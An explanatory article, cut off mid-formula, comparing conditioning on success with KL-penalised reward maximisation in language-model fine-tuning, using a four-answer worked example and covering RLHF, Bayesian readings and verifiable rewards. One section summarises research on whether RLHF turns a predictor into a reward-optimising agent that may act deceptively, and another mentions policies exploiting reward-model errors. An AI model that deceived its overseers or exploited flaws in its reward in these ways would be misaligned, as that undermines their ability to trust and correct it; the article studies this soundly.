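# Conditioning on success and KL-penalised reward maximisation: when they give the same behaviour

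## Rewards, conditioning and the distance between distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. After the initial training on text, developers usually want to shift those probabilities so that correct or helpful answers become more likely. They have two families of methods for this. In conditioning, they sample many answers, keep those that did well, and train the model to produce more like them. In reinforcement learning, they give each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and train the model to raise the average score. A common version subtracts a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

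A model conditioned on success does what the original model would have done on the occasions when it succeeded, whereas a reward maximiser does whatever scores highest, however rarely the original model would have done it. With a KL penalty, though, reward maximisation can aim at exactly the same probability distribution as conditioning, as a family of results known as control as inference shows. Whether it does varies from case to case, and the definitions and small example below help explain why.

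### Policies, base models and rewards

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each output or action in each situation. For a language model, the situation can be the text so far and the action can be the next token, a word or piece of a word, as in Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026). A whole text can also be treated as one output, as in Korbak, Perez and Buckley's *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The whole-text view is simpler and is enough for now.

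The base model, π0, is the distribution over outputs before any update. It is also called the prior, the reference policy or the behaviour policy. The reward r is a number attached to an output, and the expected reward of a policy is the average of r over the outputs the policy produces.

Suppose a model can give four answers to some question:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
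| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 |

The base model's expected reward is 0.55. A pure maximiser, meaning a policy that maximises expected reward with no penalty, answers D every time and gets a reward of 2. It would do the same if the base probability of D were one in a million. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it can happen without a flawed reward or poor exploration. Even if D really is the best answer, any probability left on A, B or C lowers the expected reward.

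### Conditioning on an event

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise probabilities on learning that something happened:

P(answer | event) = π0(answer) × P(event | answer) / P(event)

P(event | answer) is the likelihood, the chance of the event if the model gives that answer. P(event) is the overall chance of the event under the base model, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the event is "the reward is at least 1". Its likelihood is 0 for A and 1 for the other three, and its overall chance is 0.50. The rule removes A and doubles the other probabilities, giving 0, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This is the filtered distribution, which we can sample by drawing from the base model and discarding every A. B is still twice as likely as C and six times as likely as D. D's higher reward doesn't make it more likely relative to B and C, because the event depends only on whether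 the reward reaches 1.

Conditioning gets subtler when an action affects the chance of success without determining the outcome. Russo gives the example of two slot machine arms, one paying out with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505. The starting policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success gives the worse arm probability 0.495 and the better one 0.505. A policy that pulls the arms in those proportions raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the available gain. A pure maximiser would pull the better arm every time. Conditioning on success and maximising the chance of success are therefore different operations, even when the definition of success is the same.

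### Weighting by a likelihood

In the slot machine the likelihoods were fractions, and they came from the world. Nothing stops us from choosing fractions ourselves, so that better answers count for more. The standard choice is exponential:

tilted probability = π0(answer) × exp(r/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and β is a positive number. The larger β is, the less the reward changes the probabilities. With β = 1, the four base probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39. After rescaling, the tilted distribution is about 0.24, 0.39, 0.19 and 0.18. A is still possible, but its probability has fallen by more than half, and D's has more than tripled.

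The tilted distribution is still a conditional distribution if we invent an event to condition on. Suppose we flip a biased coin after each answer, and it comes up "yes" with probability exp(r − 2). Subtracting 2 keeps every probability at or below one. The chance of "yes" is then 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and C, and 1 for D. If we draw 1,000 samples from the base model and keep only those that get a "yes", we expect to keep 68 of the 500 A's, 110 of the 300 B's, 55 of the 150 C's and all 50 D's. These 283 samples have the tilted proportions. Researchers call the result of the coin flip an optimality variable, meaning an invented yes-or-no variable that is more likely to be "yes" when the reward is higher.

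The coin deserves some suspicion because somebody chose its bias, whereas whether an answer is correct is a fact about the answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the exponential form as a modelling assumption, picked so that the result matches a known kind of reinforcement learning. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) uses the word "Bayesian" more strictly, and counts an update of this shape as a literal posterior only if one fixed joint distribution contains both the answers and the signal that we condition on. The coin supplies such a signal for a single question. With many signals, all of the updates have to fit the same joint distribution, and the updates from an arbitrary collection of rewards may not.

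The tilted distribution stays close to the base model when the strength β is very large, and approaches the pure maximiser as β shrinks towards zero. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) uses the second limit to recover ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example, the tilted distribution already puts 99.96% of the probability on D at β = 0.1.

The rules depend on different features of the reward. Raising D's reward from 2 to 10 does not change the filtered distribution, because D was already over the threshold, or the pure maximiser's choice, because D already had the highest reward. But it moves the tilted distribution at β = 1 from 18% on D to about 99.8%. Adding 5 to all four of the original rewards instead leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because only differences in reward affect it. Ortega concludes that comparing behaviour before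 and after an update can reveal the relative rewards of actions in one situation, but never their absolute level.

B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their two-to-one odds under both filtering and tilting. Tilting preserves the odds between any two outputs with equal rewards, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds at every value of β.

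### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To penalise a policy for leaving the base model we need a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = the average, over outputs drawn from p, of log(p/q)

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. For the pure maximiser in the example, KL(π‖π0) is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. For the filtered distribution, it is log(1/0.50), or about 0.69. If a policy can produce an output that the base model never produces, the divergence is infinite.

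The penalised objective is expected reward minus β × KL(π‖π0), and this β is the same one that appeared in the tilted distribution. Here are the four candidates at β = 1:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from base | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Filtered, reward at least 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
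| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Pure maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

The tilted distribution has the best total of the four, and Korbak and colleagues prove that no other policy does better. The filtered distribution has a lower total than the unchanged base model, even though it doubles the expected reward. Removing A entirely adds a lot of KL, and filtering treats rewards of 1 and 2 the same. A tilted distribution with β of about 0.54 is equally far from the base model but has an expected reward of 1.28, compared with 1.10 for the filtered one. So for these rewards, filtering and penalised maximisation lead to different distributions.

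KL is a strange sort of distance, because swapping p and q changes the answer. This matters most when KL has its other job, which is measuring how far a policy still is from a target that training is supposed to reach. KL(policy‖target) usually goes by the name reverse KL, and KL(target‖policy) by forward KL. Let the filtered distribution be the target and try two policies against it:

- A policy that always answers B has a reverse KL of 0.51, a modest number. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target sometimes produces C or D and the policy never does.
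- The unmodified base model has an infinite reverse KL, because it produces A and the target never does. Its forward KL is only 0.69.

Reverse KL thus punishes probability where the target has little, and forward KL punishes missing any part of the target. (The names are not uniform. Russo attaches "forward" to KL(π‖π0) and "reverse" to KL(π0‖π), so it is safer to check the formula than to trust the word.)

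Levine gives an example in which the direction of the KL divergence determines whether the policy learns a good action or a bad one. Actions are points on a line, with high reward at −1 and +1 and low reward at 0, and the policy can only form a single hump. Supervised learning on reward-weighted samples minimises forward KL, which spreads the hump across both peaks and centres it on 0, the worst action available. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which puts the hump on one of the peaks.

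GX-Chen and colleagues show that a generalisation people often draw from such pictures, that reverse KL "seeks modes" while forward KL "covers mass", holds only when the policy is too rigid to match the target, as the hump is. If the policy can represent the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same place, where the policy equals the target. Large neural networks are closer to the flexible end, so if one of them ends up giving the same answer every time, the first thing to check is whether the target itself had nearly all of its probability on that answer, as ours did at β = 0.1.

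### Where the idea came from

The link between control and inference is older than language models; Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman's work on linear systems in 1960. The modern form dates from the 2000s. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov penalised a controller for the KL divergence between the system's controlled and uncontrolled behaviour, and found that the best behaviour is the uncontrolled probabilities multiplied by an exponential of value. Kappen, Gómez and Opper, in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), wrote the whole control objective as one KL divergence, which made computing the optimal control an inference problem. In robotics, Toussaint built a probabilistic model whose most likely trajectory is the optimal one, in *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference* (2009). Ziebart worked on the inverse problem,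 inferring rewards from the routes that drivers choose, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). He later showed, with Bagnell and Dey, how to handle information that arrives step by step, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Levine's 2018 tutorial combined these ideas in one framework built on optimality variables.

### Three things that could differ

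The claim that two training methods are equivalent could mean that they have the same target distribution, that training actually reaches the same distribution, or that the trained models behave the same way on inputs they were not trained on. Two methods can easily match in one of these respects and differ in another.

The target is the distribution that training would produce if it worked perfectly. The exact results are about this distribution, and most questions about it can be settled mathematically. The table shows that filtering at a reward of 1 and tilting at β = 1 have different targets, and better engineering can't change that. Korbak and colleagues argue for separating the choice of a target from its approximation, because a project can do one well and fail at the other.

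Two methods with the same target can still produce visibly different models, because the distribution that training reaches also depends on the direction of the KL, the number of samples, the flexibility of the network and when the developers stop. D has a base probability of 0.05, so a batch of 20 samples contains no D about 36% of the time. A model that trains only on such a batch has no example of D to copy, whatever probability the target gives D. Russo proves exact equalities for the ideal conditioned policy and, apart from one bound on approximation error, leaves finite data and imperfect networks as a separate question.

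The four-answer example covers one question with known rewards, so it does not show how a trained network will behave on new inputs. Two networks could match the tilted distribution on that question to three decimal places and still diverge on the next one, because many different settings of a network's weights produce the same probabilities on the training questions. A proof that two methods share a target does not constrain which of those settings each method finds, so we can only learn that from experiments on the trained models.

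## KL-penalised fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The KL penalty became common in language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two texts they prefer, train a reward model to predict the answers, and then fine-tune the language model to score well on the reward model while staying close to the base model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

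Korbak and colleagues give a different reason. They argue that the penalty makes this kind of fine-tuning a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The mathematics is short and exact, but it is less clear how much the word "Bayesian" adds to it.

### The identity

Write J(π) for the penalised objective and E_π for an average over outputs drawn from π:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0)

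Write π* for the tilted distribution, π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(x) = β log Z + β log(π*(x)/π0(x))

Now average both sides over outputs from π:

E_π[r] = β log Z + β E_π[log(π*/π0)]

The penalty is β E_π[log(π/π0)]. When we subtract it, π0 cancels:

J(π) = β log Z + β E_π[log(π*/π)] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the base model, the rewards and β, but not on π, so the only way to raise J is to bring π closer to π*.

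KL(π‖π*) can't be negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Hence E_π[log(π*/π)], which equals −KL(π‖π*), is at most E_π[π*/π − 1], which is at most zero. KL(π‖π*) is zero only if π and π* are the same distribution, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, and its score is β log Z.

In the four-answer example with β = 1, Z is 2.09 and log Z is 0.74. The identity gives these scores:

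| Policy | KL from the tilted distribution | Objective (0.74 minus that KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Base model | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Filtered, reward at least 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Always D | 1.73 | −1.00 |

These match the totals calculated directly from reward and KL in the previous section, except that rounding makes the last row −1.00 instead of −0.99. The filtered distribution scored below the base model because it is further from the tilted distribution.

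A real network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) that, even then, of the distributions the network can produce, the one with the highest objective has the lowest reverse KL to the tilted distribution. They note that an earlier RLHF paper mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) observes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the formula for this policy, which physicists know as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

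We can't compute Z exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text, but Z cancels when we compare two policies. In the table, the base model's reward minus KL is 0.14 higher than the filtered distribution's, so the base model is closer to the target by the same amount. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this to justify comparing training methods by reward minus KL. With this measure, we can tell which of two models is nearer the target and by how much, but not how far either is from it.

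All of this assumes a fixed, positive β, and developers don't always use one. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL instead. A controller raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, so the target distribution changed during training. The lecture also shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward increased, while the KL from the base model rose and then fluctuated. Without a penalty, the optimal policy only maximises reward, although a training run can end far from that optimum.

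### What the penalty measures

The KL penalty measures how far the fine-tuned model's distribution is from the base model's, but it is easy to misread as a penalty on each output for being improbable. In an online exchange about the equivalence, one reader used that reading to construct a counterexample in which GPT-3 has to write a 600-token essay praising a company. One method samples five essays and keeps the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive. The other searches every possible essay, scores each by its sentiment with an adjustment for its log-probability, and picks the highest-scoring one. The reader expected sampling to produce sensible essays and the search to produce "good good good", repeated for 600 tokens. These results would seem to show that the methods are not equivalent, even though both trade reward against probability under the base model.

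The answer in the thread was that the search doesn't maximise the KL-penalised objective, which ranks whole distributions over essays and can't be reproduced by scoring essays one at a time. In the four-answer example, if we score each answer by its reward plus its log-probability under the base model, A gets −0.69, B gets −0.20, C gets −0.90 and D gets −1.00, so the search would choose B. But a policy that always answers B has an objective of −0.20, well below that of the unchanged base model.

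Expanding the KL term shows what the search leaves out:

J(π) = E_π[r + β log π0] + β × (entropy of π)

Entropy is the average of −log π over the policy's own outputs. It is zero for a policy that always gives one answer, and grows as the policy spreads out. For the tilted distribution, the first part is −0.596 and the second, the entropy, is 1.334, for a total of 0.738. The search maximises only the first part.

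Implementations apply the penalty to each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives it as β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the trained model and under the base model. A policy identical to the base model therefore incurs no penalty, however strange the text it produces. The penalty for answering D is 3.00 if the policy always answers D, but only 1.26 for the tilted distribution, which gives D 18% of the time. The penalty can also be negative. The tilted distribution produces A less often than the base model does, so answering A adds 0.74 to the reward.

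With those penalties, all four answers have the same net score, 0.74. A gets 0 plus 0.74, B and C each get 1 minus 0.26, and D gets 2 minus 1.26. Moving probability from one answer to another therefore would not raise the policy's average net score.

Because the KL penalty depends on the policy, the reward changes during training. This would usually add another term to the gradient. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues show that the extra term averages to zero here, so ordinary policy-gradient algorithms can handle the penalty unmodified.

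The reader with the counterexample also argued that even a perfect model of human writing might give "good good good" a higher probability than any particular natural essay, because the number of natural essays grows exponentially with length and each one is extremely improbable. That seems right, but it does no harm if we sample from the model. Suppose the repetitive text has a probability of one in a million and natural essays share the rest. If all the rewards are equal, tilting leaves these probabilities unchanged. To be as likely as all the natural essays combined, the repetitive text needs a reward about 13.8β higher than theirs (13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million). With a strong penalty, this is a large difference in reward. With a weak penalty and a classifier that scores the word "good" very highly, the difference could be that large, but then the tilted distribution really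 is degenerate, and the reward and β are the cause.

### The evidence lower bound

We can also reach the objective from the other direction, starting with an inference problem and ending up with the penalty. Korbak and colleagues start from the optimality variable, with β set to 1 and rewards that are never positive, so that the chance of "yes" is exp(r(x)). The overall chance of "yes" under the base model is the sum of π0(x) exp(r(x)) over all outputs. If π is a policy that gives every output some probability, we can multiply and divide each term by π(x), which turns the sum into an average over π:

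log P(yes) = log E_π[π0(x) exp(r(x)) / π(x)]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (this is Jensen's inequality), so

log P(yes) ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π‖π0)

The right-hand side is the KL-penalised objective. Statisticians call P(yes) the evidence, so this objective is an evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Adjusting π to raise such a bound is called variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that would take too much computation to find exactly. By the identity, the gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*).

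In the example, with 2 subtracted from every reward as before, the chance of "yes" is 0.283 and its logarithm is −1.26. The tilted distribution attains this bound, and each of the other three policies falls short of it by its KL in the table above.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian view, unlike the reinforcement-learning view, explains the penalty. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. One such method, Generative Distributional Control, trains towards a similar target using forward KL. They infer that minimising the divergence accounts for RLHF's success. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning isn't necessary, but weaker evidence that an unpenalised run must fail. Their proof of collapse concerns the optimum, and the OLMo run improved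 for a million episodes with β at zero.

They acknowledge that they could not explain an earlier RLHF study's finding that expected reward rises roughly with the square root of KL(π‖π0) throughout training. The tilted distributions partly explain this relationship. For small departures from the base model, the gain in reward is approximately the standard deviation of the reward times √(2 × KL). In the four-answer example at β = 1, this predicts a gain of 0.37, and the actual gain is 0.39. But this approximation describes the optimum at each β and doesn't explain why a training run should pass close to those optima.

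### Where the likelihood comes from

The optimality variable counts as evidence only if it means something. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, it means that the text is inoffensive. Let r(x) be the log of the probability that text x is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and at β = 1 the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Halving β squares the likelihood. If one text has a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and another 0.6, the update favours the safer text by a factor of 1.5 at β = 1 and by 2.25 at β = 0.5. We can still read the update at β = 0.5 as conditioning on two independent judges both finding the text inoffensive, and at β = 0.1 as conditioning on ten judges agreeing. But the judges are hypothetical, and developers choose β by trial and error. At β = 2 this reading fails because it would require a fractional number of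 judges. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues describe β as a setting "without a clear meaning", and contrast it with methods in which the developer writes down the target distribution.

The exponential form is also a choice. Korbak and colleagues mention that one could instead give forbidden texts a likelihood of zero and all others a likelihood of one. With pass-or-fail rewards, shrinking β towards zero has the same effect. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more carefully calls the result a generalised Bayes update and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. These terms are fair because the factor takes the place of a likelihood in the formula, whether or not it is the probability of any observation.

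Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, try to derive the exponential from how people state preferences. They introduce a variable G, which is 1 if an answer is good, and take as their target the base model conditioned on G = 1. By Bayes' rule this needs only the ratios between the answers' chances of being good. To get the ratios they use the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of pairwise comparisons, in which each answer i has a positive quality g_i and

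P(i preferred to j) = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

They let P(G = 1 | i) stand in for g_i. Reward models trained on comparisons already set g_i to exp(r_i/γ), where γ is a scale. Putting the two together,

P(G = 1 | i) / P(G = 1 | j) = exp((r_i − r_j)/γ)

The posterior given G = 1 is then the tilted distribution with β = γ. If the rewards in our example came from such a model with γ = 1, people would prefer D to A 88% of the time, and D would be 7.4 times as likely as A to be good.

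This improves on a coin whose bias was chosen to make the algebra work, because the exponential now comes from a testable assumption about raters. The weak step is using the probability that an answer is good as a measure of its quality. If one of two excellent answers has a spelling mistake, perhaps 99% of raters will prefer the other. The derivation then makes the clean answer 99 times as likely to be good, although most people would call both good. Raters can consistently prefer one answer even when the two differ little in quality, and pairwise comparisons record only the preference. The raters' preferences don't determine the scale either. Pandey and colleagues vary γ in their experiments to trade reward against KL, as other developers vary β.

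Their method is useful whether or not we accept the derivation. They train the model towards the posterior by minimising forward KL, which ideally requires samples from the posterior. These are hard to get, so they draw 32 answers per prompt from a recent copy of the model and weight each one by how likely it is under the posterior relative to that copy. These weights are all positive, so using them alone would raise the probability of poor answers as well as good ones. They therefore subtract a second weight that reflects how likely the answer already is under the current policy, which lowers the probability of answers that the policy gives too often compared with the posterior.

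On a dialogue dataset, the resulting model beat the reference answers 95.4% of the time when scored by the reward model used in training, compared with 87.4% for the best rival method. When a separate language model judged the answers, the figures were 74.4% and 67.2%. Without the subtraction, the reward-model win rate fell from 95.4% to 58.3%. The posterior was the same in both runs, so that gap comes entirely from how well training approximated it.

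### One joint distribution

Ortega works out what follows from two conditions, posterior identification and order-independence. Posterior identification is the strict requirement described earlier, that the update is a literal posterior in one joint distribution. Order-independence means that the value attached to a state of knowledge depends only on what is known, not on the order in which the facts were learned.

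Under posterior identification the reward loses most of its freedom. Write r for the reward, V(after) for the value once the answer is settled and V(before) for the value before it is. Then

(r + V(after) − V(before)) / β = log(P(answer | prompt, signal) / P(answer | prompt))

The right-hand side is known as pointwise mutual information. It is the log of the factor by which the signal changes the answer's probability. In our example, the signal raises D's probability from 0.05 to 0.177, a factor of 3.53.

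A joint distribution also determines the update when the signal is "no". The coin gives "yes" 28.3% of the time. If it gives "no", Bayes' rule yields probabilities of 0.60, 0.26, 0.13 and 0 for the four answers. The average of the "yes" and "no" policies, weighted by how often each signal occurs, is the base model. Two arbitrary rewards will rarely satisfy this condition. Suppose a developer has one reward for "the user liked it" and another for "the user disliked it", and both updates raise the probability of D above its base rate of 5%. No joint distribution with only these two possible signals can produce both updates, because the weighted average of D's probability would have to be 5%.

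Order-independence links updates that run in opposite directions. Learning "yes" multiplies the probability of D by 3.53, and learning that the answer is D multiplies the probability of "yes" by the same factor, from 0.283 to 1. Pointwise mutual information is always symmetric in this way. The rewards we choose for updating answers on signals determine the compatible rewards for updating signals on answers. Ortega stresses that a designer who updates in only one direction can choose the rewards for that direction freely.

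A single RLHF run with bounded rewards passes the first test because we can always construct a coin for it, so the test is uninformative about ordinary RLHF. The conditions matter when a developer uses several signals and wants all of the updates to be posteriors of one model. Ortega doesn't claim that they usually are, and describes KL-regularised updates in general as only posterior-like.

Even when both conditions hold, we can't fully recover the rewards from behaviour. We have already seen that we can't recover their absolute level. We also can't separate the reward for an answer from the value of what the answer leads to, because the equation contains only their sum. For example, a policy might shift towards polite openings because politeness earns reward or because polite openings tend to precede answers that earn it. Finally, we can't separate the rewards from β, since doubling both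 leaves the policy unchanged.

### A reward for every policy

The identity also runs backwards. Take any policy π that can produce the same outputs as the base model, and define

r(x) = β log(π(x)/π0(x))

If the reward is r = β log(π/π0), then exp(r/β) = π/π0. Tilting the base model π0 by this factor gives π0 × π/π0 = π, with normalising constant Z = 1. The policy π is therefore the unique optimum for this reward.

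Suppose, for instance, that a bug leaves a model giving the four answers with probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. With β = 1 and rewards of 0.47, −1.10, −0.76 and −0.51, that broken model is exactly optimal. The base model is also optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) applies the construction by taking the log-ratio of two policies as a reward and reweighting a third policy by it. The identity describes that reweighting exactly, but the controller then takes the most probable action at every step, so its behaviour isn't a sample from the optimum.

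It is therefore trivial for a model to be optimal for some KL-penalised objective, and matching a tilted distribution doesn't show whether the model pursues the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, addresses this question. A model pretrained on text is plausibly a predictor, which estimates what text would come next. After RLHF, it might still be a predictor, now conditioned in a way that happens to score well, or it might have become an agent that optimises for reward, possibly deceptively. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judge it plausible but uncertain.

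Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which fine-tuning could fail to act as conditioning. First, a model needs planning machinery to predict how a helpful person would behave. Training might discard the rest of the simulated person and connect that machinery directly to the model's outputs. Second, a prompted model reads its condition from the prompt, but a fine-tuned model has to store it in its weights. If the condition is complicated, it might take less to store an agent that has a simple goal and works out during training what it should say. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a KL penalty, or mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF, to preserve the model's general ability to predict. They expect these to help more if the outcome depends heavily on where training started.

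The penalty determines the target in the proof, but in this argument it is a pressure on the network's internals, and whether that pressure is sufficient is an empirical question. Korbak (2024) accepts this distinction in a doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, saying that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit" and that it is a stronger claim that policies trained in practice are best seen as conditional models.

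### Whether the policy should be random at all

Korbak also set out the argument in a forum post, where commenters questioned the goal more than the mathematics. Korbak and colleagues hold that even if one text is the best, a language model shouldn't generate only that text. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, liked separating the choice of a target from the method of approximating it, but disagreed about the target. Christiano thought that the best action is not random and that a model should usually give whichever output looks best given its beliefs.

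Christiano granted that varied outputs help when we sample several times, but thought the reward should ask for them. If the task is "solve this problem, given that the previous attempts failed", a near-copy of an earlier attempt is a poor answer, and a pure maximiser will avoid it. Staying close to web text seemed to Christiano an indirect way of getting ten different samples, and more of a hack than a principle. The penalty's real uses were to keep the policy exploring and to stop it from changing faster than the reward model could keep up. (Jacob Hilton added that a well-tuned training algorithm can limit the change without any penalty in the reward.)

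This requires a richer reward than RLHF normally has. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues point out that a reward scoring one text at a time can't express a requirement such as "half of the biographies should mention a woman", because no single biography satisfies or violates it. Christiano's version avoids this limitation by letting the reward depend on earlier outputs.

Hubinger disagreed with Christiano, and considered it very important to use RLHF in a way that corresponds to a conditional of the original model. One reason was that Hubinger doubted people will ever give reliable feedback on hard tasks such as "say what is true", and staying close to existing data limits the damage from optimising against unreliable feedback. The other was that Hubinger wanted a good predictor in the first place, and a predictor is meant to stay close to the data. Korbak replied similarly that nobody has a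 perfect reward model, but that a reward model has an easier job if it only has to judge text resembling web text. Korbak's thesis develops this into the idea of a "human prior as a safety constraint", which keeps a model's behaviour within the range of things that people might do and can understand.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far we trust the reward. In the four-answer example, if the rewards are right and we need one answer, the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives the worthless answer A 24% of the time, and Christiano's complaint is justified. If D's reward of 2 is a mistake and D is harmful, the pure maximiser gives D every time, while the tilted distribution gives it 18% of the time. That is more than three times the base model's rate, so the prior limits the damage without preventing it. The prior also helps only where the base model is sound, and a base model trained on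 the internet gives some probability to a lot of bad advice.

Robert Kirk thought the case against collapse conflated collapse onto a bad output with collapse onto the best one. Collapse onto a bad output is obviously a failure, and it can stall training by ending exploration. Kirk argued that if diversity is valuable, the objective should include it. Kirk suspected that RLHF uses the KL penalty to aid optimisation, and that whether people wanted the posterior all along is an empirical question.

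Kirk also asked what happens when the model interacts with something during training, such as a search engine or a person. In that case we seem to want good decisions rather than a faithful distribution over texts. Korbak answered that such a policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that collapsing each of them onto the best action is arguably what we want from reinforcement learning. On this account, the choice depends on whether a language model is meant to make decisions or to store human knowledge and reasoning. The proof also assumes that the policy chooses the entire output, which isn't true in Kirk's setting. If a search engine writes part of the transcript, tilting the distribution over transcripts also makes favourable search results more likely, which no policy can do.

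## Pass-or-fail rewards and the model conditioned on being correct

Developers who train language models on mathematics and code can often replace the learned reward model with a verifier, a program that gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). As β shrinks, the penalised optimum approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, so conditioning and penalised maximisation have almost the same target. But the trained models often look quite different from that target. They give less varied answers than the base model, and some solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts.

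### Many maximisers, one filtered distribution

Take the four answers again, with base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and suppose that a verifier rejects A and accepts the other three. D no longer has an advantage over B and C, and every policy that avoids A is a pure maximiser:

| Policy | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
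| Always D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Filtered | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.69 |

There are infinitely many more. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy, because expected reward alone gives no reason to choose one of these policies over another. KL from the base model does, and the filtered distribution always has the lowest. To see why, let c be the base model's chance of being correct, here 0.50. The base probability of a correct answer is c times its filtered probability, so for any policy q that gives only correct answers,

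KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖filtered) + log(1/c)

The last term is 0.69 whatever q is, and the other term is zero only when q is the filtered distribution.

Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and doesn't change the correct answers' odds relative to each other. In the example, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 73% at β = 1 and to 99.995% at β = 0.1. As β falls towards zero, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero and the tilted distribution converges to the filtered one. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) proved this convergence in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and Dymetman extended it to forward KL.

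This holds only in the limit. Each positive β has one optimum, which approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks towards zero. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and all the policies in the table tie again. Many RLVR runs set β to zero, and for those runs the filtered distribution is only one of many maximisers.

With graded rewards, the limit is the base model conditioned on getting the highest possible reward, which left only D in the original example. Pass-or-fail rewards differ in that many answers usually share the top score.

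### A target that forbids every error

How close the tilted distribution is to the filtered one depends on the measure. Let μ be the share of correct answers under the tilted distribution. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 1 − μ, and the forward KL, KL(filtered‖tilted), is log(1/μ). When 90% of the answers are correct, the total variation distance is 0.10 and the forward KL is 0.105. Both go to zero as β goes to zero.

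The reverse KL, KL(tilted‖filtered), is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution produces some wrong answers. It is also infinite for any standard language model in place of the tilted distribution, because such a model gives every possible next token a non-zero probability. By this measure, a model that errs once in a billion answers is as far from the filtered distribution as one that errs half the time.

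Developers therefore can't train a model by minimising reverse KL to the filtered distribution. Dymetman correctly describes this as a structural impossibility that no tuning of β can remove, but it matters less than it sounds because KL-penalised training minimises reverse KL to the *tilted* distribution. That divergence is finite, and at a small β the tilted distribution is almost identical to the filtered one. The infinity causes trouble only when the network can't match the tilted distribution and training produces a different distribution instead. Forward KL to the filtered distribution is finite for any model that gives every correct answer some probability.

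### From β to a share of correct answers

β by itself says little about how accurate the target is. Because tilting adds 1/β to the log-odds of being correct, we can solve for the β that gives a chosen share μ:

β = 1 / ( log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − c)/c) )

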